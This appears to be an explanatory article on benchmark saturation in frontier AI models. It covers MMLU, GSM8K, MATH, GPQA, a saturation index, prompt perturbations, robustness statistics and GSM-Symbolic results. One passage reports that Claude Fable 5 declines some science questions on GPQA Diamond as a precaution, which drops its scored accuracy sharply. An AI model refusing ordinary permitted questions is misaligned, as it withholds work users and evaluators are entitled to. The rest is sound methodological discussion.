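# Benchmark saturation and hidden brittleness in frontier AI models

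## What saturation and brittleness mean, and how one could hide the other

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Each question is called an item, and the score is normally the percentage of items a model answers correctly. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators rely on them to decide what the model is fit for.

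Leading models now score close to the maximum on many of the best-known benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated, roughly, when the top models are so close together near the highest attainable score that it no longer separates them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests that were supposed to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Researchers have also found that a model can answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it, changes its numbers or asks it again. Such a failure is called brittleness if the new version is no harder than the original, and a near-perfect score could conceal it. But a model can also lose points on changed questions because the change made them harder, scores vary from run to run, the answer key contains mistakes, or the grading software misread the answers.

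### Four benchmarks and the scores on them

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for professional exams. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4% in 2026, and recommends MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten answer options instead of four, for telling the best models apart.

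*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems from OpenAI. The mathematics is simple, but even the largest language models did badly on it at the time. In one problem, paraphrased from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find how many clips she sold in the two months. Half of 48 is 24, so the answer is 72. The solver has to assume that each friend bought one clip, and small gaps like this will matter later. The directory There's An AI For That lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024, and describes GSM8K as saturated by all frontier models and useful today mostly as a smoke test.

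*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a harder benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The model has to write out a final answer, such as 2/3, which a program compares with the key. Testers now mostly run a subset of 500 problems, MATH-500. Two independent testing firms publish leaderboards for it. GPT-5 leads Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* with 99.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro leads Vals AI's *MATH 500* with 96.4% and GPT-5 has 96.0%. GPT-5's two scores differ by 3.4 points, or 17 problems, although both firms used the same questions. The difference presumably comes from the settings or the grading. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores on it have saturated.

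GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search would not help much. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside it scored 34% after more than half an hour each with unrestricted web access. Most testers use GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 93.7% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, and 92.6% for Claude Fable 5. Its results table has no row for MMLU, GSM8K or MATH. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives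 GPT-6 Astra 96.3%, which differs from OpenAI's figure by less than one question.

The best of those six models answered about seven more of the 198 questions correctly than the worst. That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its composite index of model intelligence, calling it an exceptional test that models had saturated.

### A definition of saturation that can be computed

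People use "saturated" loosely, sometimes for any benchmark on which models beat humans. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. Human performance isn't part of the definition, since two models can both outscore people and still differ clearly from each other. The paper uses "stagnation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling. If five models are stuck at 40%, they may all lack the same skill, or the questions may be too noisy to show which of them has it, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

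To put a number on this they take the five best scores on a benchmark, from s₁ down to s₅. A score from a limited number of questions is uncertain in the way an opinion poll is, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is about

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / m )

Ordinarily m would be the number of items, n. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the giants would otherwise appear to have almost no uncertainty. They then combine the errors of the first and fifth model, divide the gap between the two scores by the result, and convert the ratio R into an index S between 0 and 1:

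SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

When the gap is small relative to the uncertainty, R is near 0 and S is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues label an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

On MATH-500, for example, OpenAI's o3 ranks first in the study's data with 99.2%, and Claude Opus 4 ranks fifth with 98.2%. Using the square root of 500, or 22.4, as the sample size gives standard errors of 1.9 points for o3, 2.8 points for Claude Opus 4, and 3.4 points for the gap between them. Since that gap is 1 point, R is 0.30 and S is exp(−0.087), or 0.92. The same calculation gives an S of about 0.93 for GPQA Diamond, using OpenAI's September 2026 figures of 96.0% for the first model and 93.7% for the fifth. By contrast, the leading models on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions, were 11.4 points apart in the study's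 data, which gives an S of 0.22.

The use of √n strongly affects the result. If all 500 items count, the standard error of the gap on MATH-500 shrinks to 0.7 points, R rises to 1.40 and S drops to 0.14, which is low on the same scale. Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice across their whole sample. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same label. The practical conclusion for MATH-500 stays the same, because a gap of 1.40 standard errors is still below the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require to call two scores different.

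Another problem is that the formula has no separate term for how high the scores are, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score any model has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed benchmark, gets an index of 0.99 with top models at around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe as stagnation. An index of 0.9 shows that the top models' scores are close together, but readers have to check the raw scores to see whether they are near the top of the scale.

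### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues used this index to examine 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from reports that large AI developers published between 2022 and 2025. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 rated very high. Because the labels depend so much on √n, "nearly half" is better treated as a rough estimate.

Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years, but this difference is not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that included several benchmark properties, age and number of items were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of tuning against the same fixed questions push scores closer together, but say their data cannot establish the cause. The effect of the number of items is partly built into S,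 because more items lower the standard error, which lowers S.

Keeping test questions private made no measurable difference to how quickly benchmarks saturated. This was surprising, because many benchmark makers keep questions private to stop models from training on them. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a firm conclusion. Private questions may also be worth having because they can make scores more trustworthy, even if the benchmark saturates as fast as a public one. In its September 2026 revision, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of held-out material in its index to 40% to make gaming harder.

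Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of the same age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, among those that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. But OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra now shows five models scoring between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and GPT-6 Astra scoring 99.9% on the third.

### Three ways to change a question

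A score near 100% means that a model answered nearly every question correctly in one wording. Testers seldom try other wordings, so saturation could hide brittleness. Two models that both score 96% might differ widely in how well they handle rephrased questions, and their scores wouldn't show it. To check, researchers make a perturbation, a deliberate change to a question or prompt, and see whether the answer stays correct.

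The meaning of a failure depends on how the problem was changed. A meaning-preserving change, such as a typo or a rewording, doesn't change the correct answer. A template variant has new names or numbers, but the original method still solves it. A harder variant needs more steps, more knowledge or a different method. The problem about Natalia's clips can illustrate all three kinds of change.

| Change | Question | Answer |
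|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving (typo) | Natalia sold clips to 48 freinds in April and half as many clips in May. How many clips did she sell in the two months? | 72 |
| Meaning-preserving (rewording) | In April, 48 friends bought clips from Natalia. Her sales in May were half of April's. What is her total for both months? | 72 |
| Template variant | Omar sold badges to 86 friends in March and half as many badges in April. How many badges did he sell in the two months? | 129 |
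| Harder variant (extra step) | Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April, half as many clips in May, and in June a third of her April and May total. How many clips did she sell in the three months? | 96 |
| Harder variant (different method) | Natalia sold 72 clips over April and May, and half as many in May as in April. How many did she sell in April? | 48 |

A model that reliably solves the original question but fails the version with the typo would show brittleness in its plainest form. Failing the last question in the table might only show that the model is better at addition than at setting up equations.

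The categories in the table are harder to separate in practice. Replacing 48 with 4,738 leaves the method unchanged but creates more chances for an arithmetic error. Replacing it with 47 means Natalia sells 23 and a half clips in May, which makes the variant a bad question. A rewording that says she "sold 48 clips" makes the problem slightly easier, because the solver no longer has to assume that each friend bought one clip. Adding that three of the friends live on the same street leaves the answer at 72, but the solver now has to recognise that detail as irrelevant. GSM-Symbolic, the best-known set of variants of GSM8K, contains both new numbers and irrelevant details, and much of the dispute about it is over which kind of change they are.

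### What looks like brittleness and is not

A model is brittle if it answers a question correctly but fails a changed version that requires no more ability. This definition excludes models that also fail the original, because they lack the ability, and models that fail only a harder version, because they may lack the extra ability it requires.

Chance is more troublesome, because language models usually produce their answers with some randomness. A model that solves an item nine times in ten will sometimes fail it even when the item hasn't changed. If a researcher alters only the items a model got right, the model will therefore fail some of them even if the alterations have no effect. The researcher can account for this by also asking the unaltered questions again and comparing the results. Humanity's First Exam, a recent set of questions that people find easy, relies on such repeated tries.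 Epoch AI, a research group, gave some idea of the ordinary variation when it reran GPQA Diamond and compared its results with the developers' own. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.9% in its developer's test and 73.2% in Epoch AI's, Llama 4 Maverick scored 69.8% and 67%, and Mistral Large scored 48.6% and 51.3%. The standard errors were around 3 points, so chance alone could account for these gaps.

Scoring methods can distort benchmark results far more than chance. Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions as a precaution, and when Vals AI tested it on GPQA Diamond, an older model answered the refused questions in its place. The result was 93.18%. With the refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The 38-point difference reflects how refusals were handled, not how well the model copes with altered questions. Faulty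 answer keys have similar effects. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

Memorisation is the hardest case to distinguish from brittleness. A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Akhtar and colleagues cite one analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples, and they mark MATH-500 as contaminated in their own records. A model that has only memorised "72" as the answer to the question about Natalia will get it right until somebody changes the 48. The failure then looks like brittleness, but the model never had the ability that its original score suggested.

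Comparing how a model responds to different changes helps somewhat in telling memorization from sensitivity to wording. A model that memorized the answer should often still get a question right after a typo is added, because 72 is still correct, but should get it wrong once the numbers change. A model that can do the sum but struggles with unfamiliar wording should show the reverse. Entirely new questions of the same type and difficulty are a better check, because a model that relied on memory will do worse on them however they are worded. In practice, a model can have memorized some items and understood others, in which case both explanations apply to the same score.

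### The argument, premise by premise

A benchmark may be saturated simply because models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that if a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, then scores near its ceiling are a sign of mastery, and saturation is good news. Anyone who claims that a high score hid a weakness has to rule out this explanation.

1. The model scores near the maximum on a benchmark.
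2. It loses points on a changed version of the same questions.
3. The change demands no more ability than the original questions did.
4. The loss is larger than noise and scoring errors can account for.
5. So the high score hid brittleness.

The opening premise is easy to check but easy to forget. Many well-known demonstrations of fragility used models that scored far below the ceiling even on the original questions, so they provide little evidence about what a score of 96% hides.

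The loss in score needed to support the fourth premise depends on the number of items. If a model scores 96% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, its score on an altered version has to be about 4 points lower for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This estimate treats the two results as independent samples, uses the ordinary standard error, and counts all 198 items. On the test portion of GSM8K, which has about 1,000 questions, a 2-point loss is enough for a model at 95%. Matching each altered question with its original can reveal smaller effects, provided the researcher also knows how often the model's answers change when the same question is repeated. But adding items does not correct the errors caused by a grader that misreads the altered format or a variant whose new answer nobody checked.

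Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. Hardly anyone would dispute it for a typo. It is plausible for new numbers but needs checking, and it may be false for added sentences or extra steps, in which case the lost points measure difficulty rather than brittleness. Scores alone cannot settle this, because a 10-point drop looks the same whether the cause is harder questions or brittleness. The evidence has to come from comparing the questions: which steps each version requires, whether the variant needs more arithmetic, and whether people who can solve the original solve the variant about as often.

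## Whether a high score makes a model robust or only leaves it less room to vary

Someone who has mastered long division gets the right answer however the teacher words the problem. If language models are similar, a score near 100% is good evidence that small changes to a prompt won't cause errors, and a saturated benchmark hides little brittleness. But a model that is right 97% of the time has few answers that can change from one prompt to the next, so its scores would vary little whether or not mastery had made it robust.

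### The case that mastery brings robustness

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes robust on a task simply by mastering it. They tested nine open-weight (publicly downloadable) models: two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta, Mistral Large 3, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V2.5 and phi-4. Each model answered 100 items from each of six datasets. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), 92% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 76% on MMLU, 73% on RewardBench (judging the quality of other models' answers), 61% on MMLU-Pro and 45% on GPQA.

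Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested every model on every item in 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings of the prompt, either two or four worked examples, two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is) and three levels of noise. The prompt had no added noise, a tab or similar character in place of each space, or a string of 70 random characters at the beginning and end. An item counts as robust only if the model gives the same final answer in all 24 configurations, whether that answer is right or wrong. The model's output consistency is the share of items that are robust.

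Output consistency rose almost one for one with accuracy (the regression slope was 1.05), and accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, where the models scored 95% to 97%, they gave the same answer all 24 times for 81% to 94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found the same pattern in existing results from ToRR, a collection of ten table-reasoning datasets, where performance and robustness correlated at 0.91. They conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, and that models are already reliable enough to use on older, easier tasks.

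To test the objection that high scores leave little room for inconsistency, the researchers calculated how consistent each model would be if its 24 answers were independent and each had a chance of being correct equal to the model's overall accuracy. At 97% accuracy, this baseline is 0.97²⁴, or 48%. The real models exceeded their baselines by an average of 43.4 percentage points on IMDB and 62.9 on BoolQ.

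The paper acknowledges that the study left out closed models because of cost, that it tested only light changes that preserve meaning, and that the result may not carry over to deliberate attacks or to tasks that involve using tools. The evidence about saturation is also limited, because only two of the six datasets, IMDB and BoolQ, had scores near the ceiling, and both offer just two possible answers. The best score on MMLU was 84%. Models with similar accuracy also differed in consistency. The two gpt-oss models scored about one point apart on BoolQ, yet the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

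### How many answers can change

Suppose a model scores *a* with one prompt and *b* with another on the same items. The share of items that flip, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, has to lie within these limits:

|a − b| ≤ flips ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

The limits follow from a formula in Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), *Beyond accuracy*, which compares the errors of image-recognition networks with those of people. If a model gets 70 of 100 items right with each of two prompts, it makes 30 errors each time. If those errors all fall on the same items, nothing flips, and if they all fall on different items, 60 items flip. A model that gets 97 right makes three errors each time, so at most six items can flip. If the errors fell at random, about 42% of items would flip at 70% accuracy and 6% at 97%. Comparing raw flip rates across easy and hard datasets will therefore tend to show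 more stability on the easy ones, even if the model is equally sensitive to wording on both.

A very low score also leaves a model less room to vary. In the ToRR results for FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest robustness score, at 0.63. With an accuracy of 4%, it is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails.

The limits are looser with 24 configurations. At 97% accuracy, each configuration gets three of every 100 reviews wrong. If those errors all fell on different reviews, the 24 configurations could miss 72 in total, leaving only 28 that the model always gets right. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't guarantee the 81% to 94% that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues observed on IMDB. Their comparison with chance is still misleading because it treats every item as equally hard.

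A model might instead be certain to classify 90 of 100 reviews correctly and have a 70% chance on each of the other ten, which are perhaps sarcastic. Its average accuracy is again 97%. The chance of getting one of the difficult reviews right 24 times in a row is about 1 in 5,000, so the model is consistent on almost exactly 90% of the reviews, compared with the baseline of 48%. The changes of phrasing and noise have no effect in this example, and 24 runs of a single prompt would give the same 90%. A model can therefore beat the baseline by about 40 points simply because some items are easier than others.

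The correlation between accuracy and consistency also comes partly from how the two are measured. Any item that a model gets right in all 24 configurations raises both numbers. Wrong answers count as consistent only if the model picks the same wrong option every time, which is less likely with MMLU-Pro's ten options than with BoolQ's two.

### Why borderline questions are the most sensitive

Educational testers have a standard way of describing how the chance of a right answer depends on the pupil and the question, known as item response theory. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) applies its simplest formula, with one number for a language model's ability and one for a question's difficulty. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, use a version in which the first number varies with the prompt. Putting the two together gives

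P = σ(ability − difficulty + prompt effect)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The quantity inside the brackets is the log-odds of a right answer, ln(P / (1 − P)). It is 0 when the model has an even chance, about 2.9 when P is 0.95, and grows without limit as P approaches 1.

A prompt with an effect of −0.5 lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 on every question, but the drop in percentage points depends on the model's starting accuracy.

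| Chance of a right answer before | After a prompt effect of −0.5 | Points lost | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 2% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 70% | 58.6% | 11.4 | 38% |
| 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 | 60% |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 64% |

Awkward wording that cuts the odds of a correct answer by about 40% lowers a 50% score by about 12 points but a 95% score by only 3, so the higher-scoring model looks more robust. Counting errors gives the opposite impression, because that model's errors rise by 60% and the other's by about a quarter. A customer who relies on the 95% model will see eight failures per 100 questions instead of five.

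The S-curve is steepest in the middle, where ability and difficulty are equal. Its slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.50 and 0.05 when P is 0.95. A small change is therefore most likely to alter the answers to questions at the edge of a model's ability. Those answers also vary most when nothing has changed. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree half the time if P is 0.50 and about one time in ten if P is 0.95. On this reasoning, a harder benchmark, with more borderline questions, should usually be more sensitive to prompts, so it is surprising that the MMLU-Pro paper reported the opposite after testing 24 prompts.

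The link between accuracy and stability was already visible in 2024. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, gave eight open models 12 different prompts for each item in four datasets, and measured how often two prompts led to different results. If *k* of the 12 prompts produce a right answer, the item's sensitivity is

S = k(12 − k) / 66

since there are 66 possible pairs of prompts. It is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, 0.17 if it fails once, and 0.55 if it is right half the time. The average over all items is the model's PromptSensiScore. On the three easier datasets, two of multiple-choice questions and one of programming problems, the more accurate models had lower scores, in a roughly straight line. For three models on one of those datasets, the items with the most stable answers were also the ones on which the model gave its chosen answer the highest probability.

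Both findings fit the item-response curve, though the first results partly from how the measure is calculated. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a PromptSensiScore below 0.1 as high robustness. Because *k*(12 − *k*) approaches zero as *k* approaches 12, any model that averages more than about 95% over the 12 prompts must score below 0.1, however its errors are distributed. Every leading model would therefore count as highly robust on a saturated benchmark.

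In their appendix, Zhuo and colleagues report a case where the more accurate model was also more sensitive to the prompt. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o averaged 79.8% with a PromptSensiScore of 0.15, while Llama3-70B averaged 70.8% with a score of only 0.07. Llama3-70B tended to fail its hard problems under every prompt. GPT-4o often solved its hard problems under some prompts and failed them under others, which raised both its accuracy and its sensitivity. Its sensitivity would eventually fall if it learned to solve those problems under every prompt, but improvement before that point can make a model less predictable.

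### How totals stay still while answers flip

In experiments, the same prompt change often helps a model on some questions and hurts it on others, and the gains and losses roughly cancel. The formula with a single prompt effect can't represent this, because it shifts performance on every question in the same direction, so the total score has to move as well.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The strings carried no information, and the questions didn't change. Each model answered each question 20 times without the strings and 20 times with them, twice with each of ten strings. The researchers compared each question's success rates in the two conditions, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% on MMLU-Pro without the strings and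 lost 2.1 points with them. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its success rate fell by an average of 26.2 points. GPT-5.5 scored 80.2% without the strings and gained 0.3 points with them, but its success rate fell by 10.0 points on its worst-affected tenth of questions.

Rewording has a similar effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with deliberate randomness turned off. It compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across several rewordings. On a sample of MATH-500, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both ways, but its result changed on 9.7% of the questions, about half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The effect can be larger for weak models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9%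 both ways, but its result changed on 23.1% of the questions. That figure includes switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

Overall scores can also hide variation in individual subjects. Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates each. The difference between the best and worst template was fairly small when averaged over all 57 subjects, but within single subjects it was around 10 points for most models. Some of this gap is expected, because a subject has only a few hundred questions, so its score moves noticeably when a few answers change between right and wrong.

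Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested whether the phrasing, the number of examples, the noise or the temperature changed the models' accuracy. The effects were mostly insignificant and always tiny, so they infer that the perturbations act like arbitrary noise. But their test measures only shifts in average accuracy, so it can't detect cancellations like these, where a new phrasing turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

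A high score limits how many answers can change while the total stays the same. A model at 97% has only three wrong answers per 100 that a new prompt could correct, so if its total stays at 97%, it can have lost at most three others. At 70%, it could lose up to 30 per 100 with no change in the total. This is a reason to trust high scores, since an unchanged total of 97% rules out widespread flipping between those two prompts.

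A high score doesn't rule out failures when questions are reworded. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K questions in Faghih and colleagues' sample, and 93.6% when they scored each question by the model's most common result across rewordings. Only 3.1% of the questions changed between right and wrong by that measure. But on 15% of the questions, more than twice the model's 6% error rate on the originals, it was right with at least one wording and wrong with at least one other.

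### Comparisons that allow for headroom

Headroom is the distance between a score and the maximum. To tell whether a model is more robust or just has less headroom, researchers can match questions on difficulty. They run each unaltered question many times, estimate each model's chance of answering it correctly, and compare the models only on questions where those chances are equal. They then use new runs to measure how altering those questions affects accuracy. Reusing the old runs would let luck distort the result, because a model that happened to answer a question correctly 20 times out of 20 will tend to do worse next time even if the question is unchanged. Alternatively, researchers can compare losses in log-odds or the relative increase in errors.

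The choice can change the conclusion completely, as two models from Faghih and colleagues' GSM8K results show.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original wording | 94.0% | 62.7% |
| Average accuracy across wordings | 89.7% | 58.3% |
| Points lost | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Increase in errors | 72% | 12% |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The two models are equally robust when measured in percentage points, but rewording hurt GPT-4.1 far more by either of the other measures. The stronger model might be more brittle, but faulty rewordings would produce the same numbers. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K, whatever their starting score, as would be expected if a few per cent of the new questions no longer had the original answer. Such mistakes would most affect a model that solves nearly everything. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the rewordings and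 agreed in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, that they asked exactly the same thing. Faghih and colleagues say that stricter checks did not alter their conclusions. But the remaining few per cent are about as large as the loss, so deciding between the two explanations would require reading the versions that GPT-4.1 failed.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make none of these comparisons. They relate consistency to raw accuracy, and their two other measures of robustness start from the same right-or-wrong scores without adjusting for difficulty. They come closest when they compare models with similar totals, which is how they found the 22-point gap between the two gpt-oss models on BoolQ. *ProSA* doesn't adjust for headroom either. It analyzes confidence question by question, which helps explain where the instability occurs but can't show that a strong model resists a given prompt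 effect better than a weak one.

Zhang and colleagues do use log-odds, and some of their results suggest that irrelevant text affects models somewhat less on questions they know well. They tested whether adding nonsense text changed a model's success rate most on the questions it was unsure about, judging by its results without that text. Using separate runs to measure uncertainty and change, they found a modest correlation of 0.21. A correlation remained when they switched to log-odds, so it can't be entirely due to success rates having more room to change on uncertain questions.

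The same study gives reasons not to rely on a model's total score to judge its robustness. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were one point apart on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-5.4 lost more than twice as much on its worst tenth of questions. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering closed most of that gap, which suggests that how a model answers can matter as much as how much it knows. Training can also raise accuracy and instability together. The instruction-tuned version of the small open model gemma-4-12B scored 78.5% on MMLU, 20 points above the version without that training, but its average loss on its worst tenth of questions was also greater, at 40.7 points compared with 24.5.

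Results on longer tasks are similar. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents that browse the web, handle files or deal with customers. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and on the benchmark with graded difficulty, robustness did not vary systematically with task difficulty. The paper measures robustness to rewording as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals. This ratio favors models with high scores, since the prompt effect of −0.5 in the earlier table gives 0.76 for a model that starts at 50% and 0.97 for one that starts at 95%. More accurate models should therefore have looked more robust even if rewording affected them as much as before, yet the gains from the latest models were generally modest. The overall reliability score also covers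 qualities such as stable costs and well-calibrated confidence, so its slow rise is weaker evidence about wording alone.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa offers another correction. Geirhos and colleagues use it to compare how often two sets of answers agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

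A kappa of 1 means that the errors fall on exactly the same items, and 0 means they overlap no more than by chance. If a model scores 70% with two prompts and 10% of items flip between right and wrong, kappa is 0.76. If it scores 97% with both and 4% flip, kappa is only 0.31, because 4% is close to what random errors would produce for a model that accurate. The more accurate model is therefore less consistent about which questions it gets wrong, even though fewer of its answers flip.

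Kappa becomes unreliable at the high scores typical of saturated benchmarks. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that it is undefined when both scores are perfect and always zero when only one is. It is also very noisy when scores are close to perfect. In the 97% example with 100 items, the two prompts produce three errors each and share one. If they shared two, kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.66.

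Testers can only make up for having so few errors to study by using more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the prompt effect of −0.5 at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 250 questions per version if the model answers each correctly half the time, and about 1,060 if it answers each correctly 95% of the time. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, too few to detect the effect reliably in a single run of each version.

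## Maths questions with new names, numbers and irrelevant details

Testers who run short of questions can make more by changing the names and numbers in old ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), producing 50 new versions of each of 100 questions from the GSM8K test set. The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 language models on the 5,000 new questions, and 22 scored lower than on the originals. The researchers suggested that language models reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than really reasoning. The paper drew millions of views online, and in 2026 people were still sharing it as evidence about current models.

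Most of the 25 models were small and scored far below the maximum on GSM8K. Only four, all from OpenAI, got at least 93 of the 100 original questions right, so their results matter most for judging whether a saturated score hides brittleness.

### How one question becomes fifty

In one of the original questions, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the solver must find how many balls came in the tube. The first three numbers add up to 48, so the answer is 62 − 48 = 14.

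Mirzadeh and colleagues turned this into a template by replacing the name, the relative and all the numbers with blanks. The relative can be a nephew, a cousin or a brother. The numbers of blocks, animals and rings (*x*, *y* and *z*) each lie between 5 and 100, the number of balls between 85 and 200, and the total between 100 and 500. The numbers also have to satisfy

x + y + z + balls = total

Suppose a program picks the name Maria, a cousin, 47 blocks, 23 animals, 68 rings and 121 balls, for a total of 259. The new question gives the first three numbers and the total, and the solver has to find the number of balls, which is 259 − (47 + 23 + 68) = 259 − 138 = 121. The story and the method are the same as before, so this is a template variant.

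Other templates need extra conditions, for example that a number divides evenly, so that quantities such as toys stay whole. The researchers read ten random variants of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They then divided the 5,000 variants into 50 sets of 100, with one variant of each template per set, so that every model had 50 scores to compare with its score on the originals.

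Each prompt included eight solved problems and an instruction to reason step by step. Every model except the two o1 models, whose settings users could not control, was set to produce its most likely next word each time, which removed deliberate randomness from the answers.

The researchers also made versions with one or two added clauses that affect the answer, and a version called GSM-NoOp (for "no operation") with an irrelevant detail added. In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

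### What the strongest models of 2024 lost

These are the average scores of three of the leading models, in per cent.

| Version | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original questions | 95.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| New names and numbers | 94.9 | 94.5 | 92.7 |
| One added clause | 93.9 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| Two added clauses | 88.0 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| Irrelevant detail (NoOp) | 63.1 | 66.0 | 77.4 |

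New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o, and o1-mini did slightly better on the new questions. Only o1-preview did noticeably worse, scoring 3.3 points lower. Even that drop might be serious for a model that started so close to 100%, since its errors rose from 4 per 100 questions to 7.3 and its log-odds of a right answer fell by 0.64. Gemma2-9b-it, an open model from Google, had a similar fall in log-odds, 0.57, when its score dropped from 87.0% to 79.1%. But o1-preview got only four of the original questions wrong, and its original score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the drop. The model also scored 95.4% on the versions with one added clause, which should be harder.

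Adding clauses makes the questions harder, so a lower score on them doesn't necessarily indicate brittleness. But the harder questions did show a difference in ability that the originals had not. GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini both scored 95.0% on the original questions, but with two added clauses GPT-4o scored 88.0% and GPT-4o-mini 72.4%.

Adding irrelevant details lowered scores far more than changing names and numbers did. GPT-4o lost 31.9 points, o1-mini 27.0 and o1-preview 18.6, drops much too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o went from five errors per 100 questions to 37. If the NoOp questions require no more ability than the originals, this is strong evidence that the models were brittle despite their near-perfect scores. The plain variants provide hardly any such evidence for these three models.

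### The argument for pattern matching

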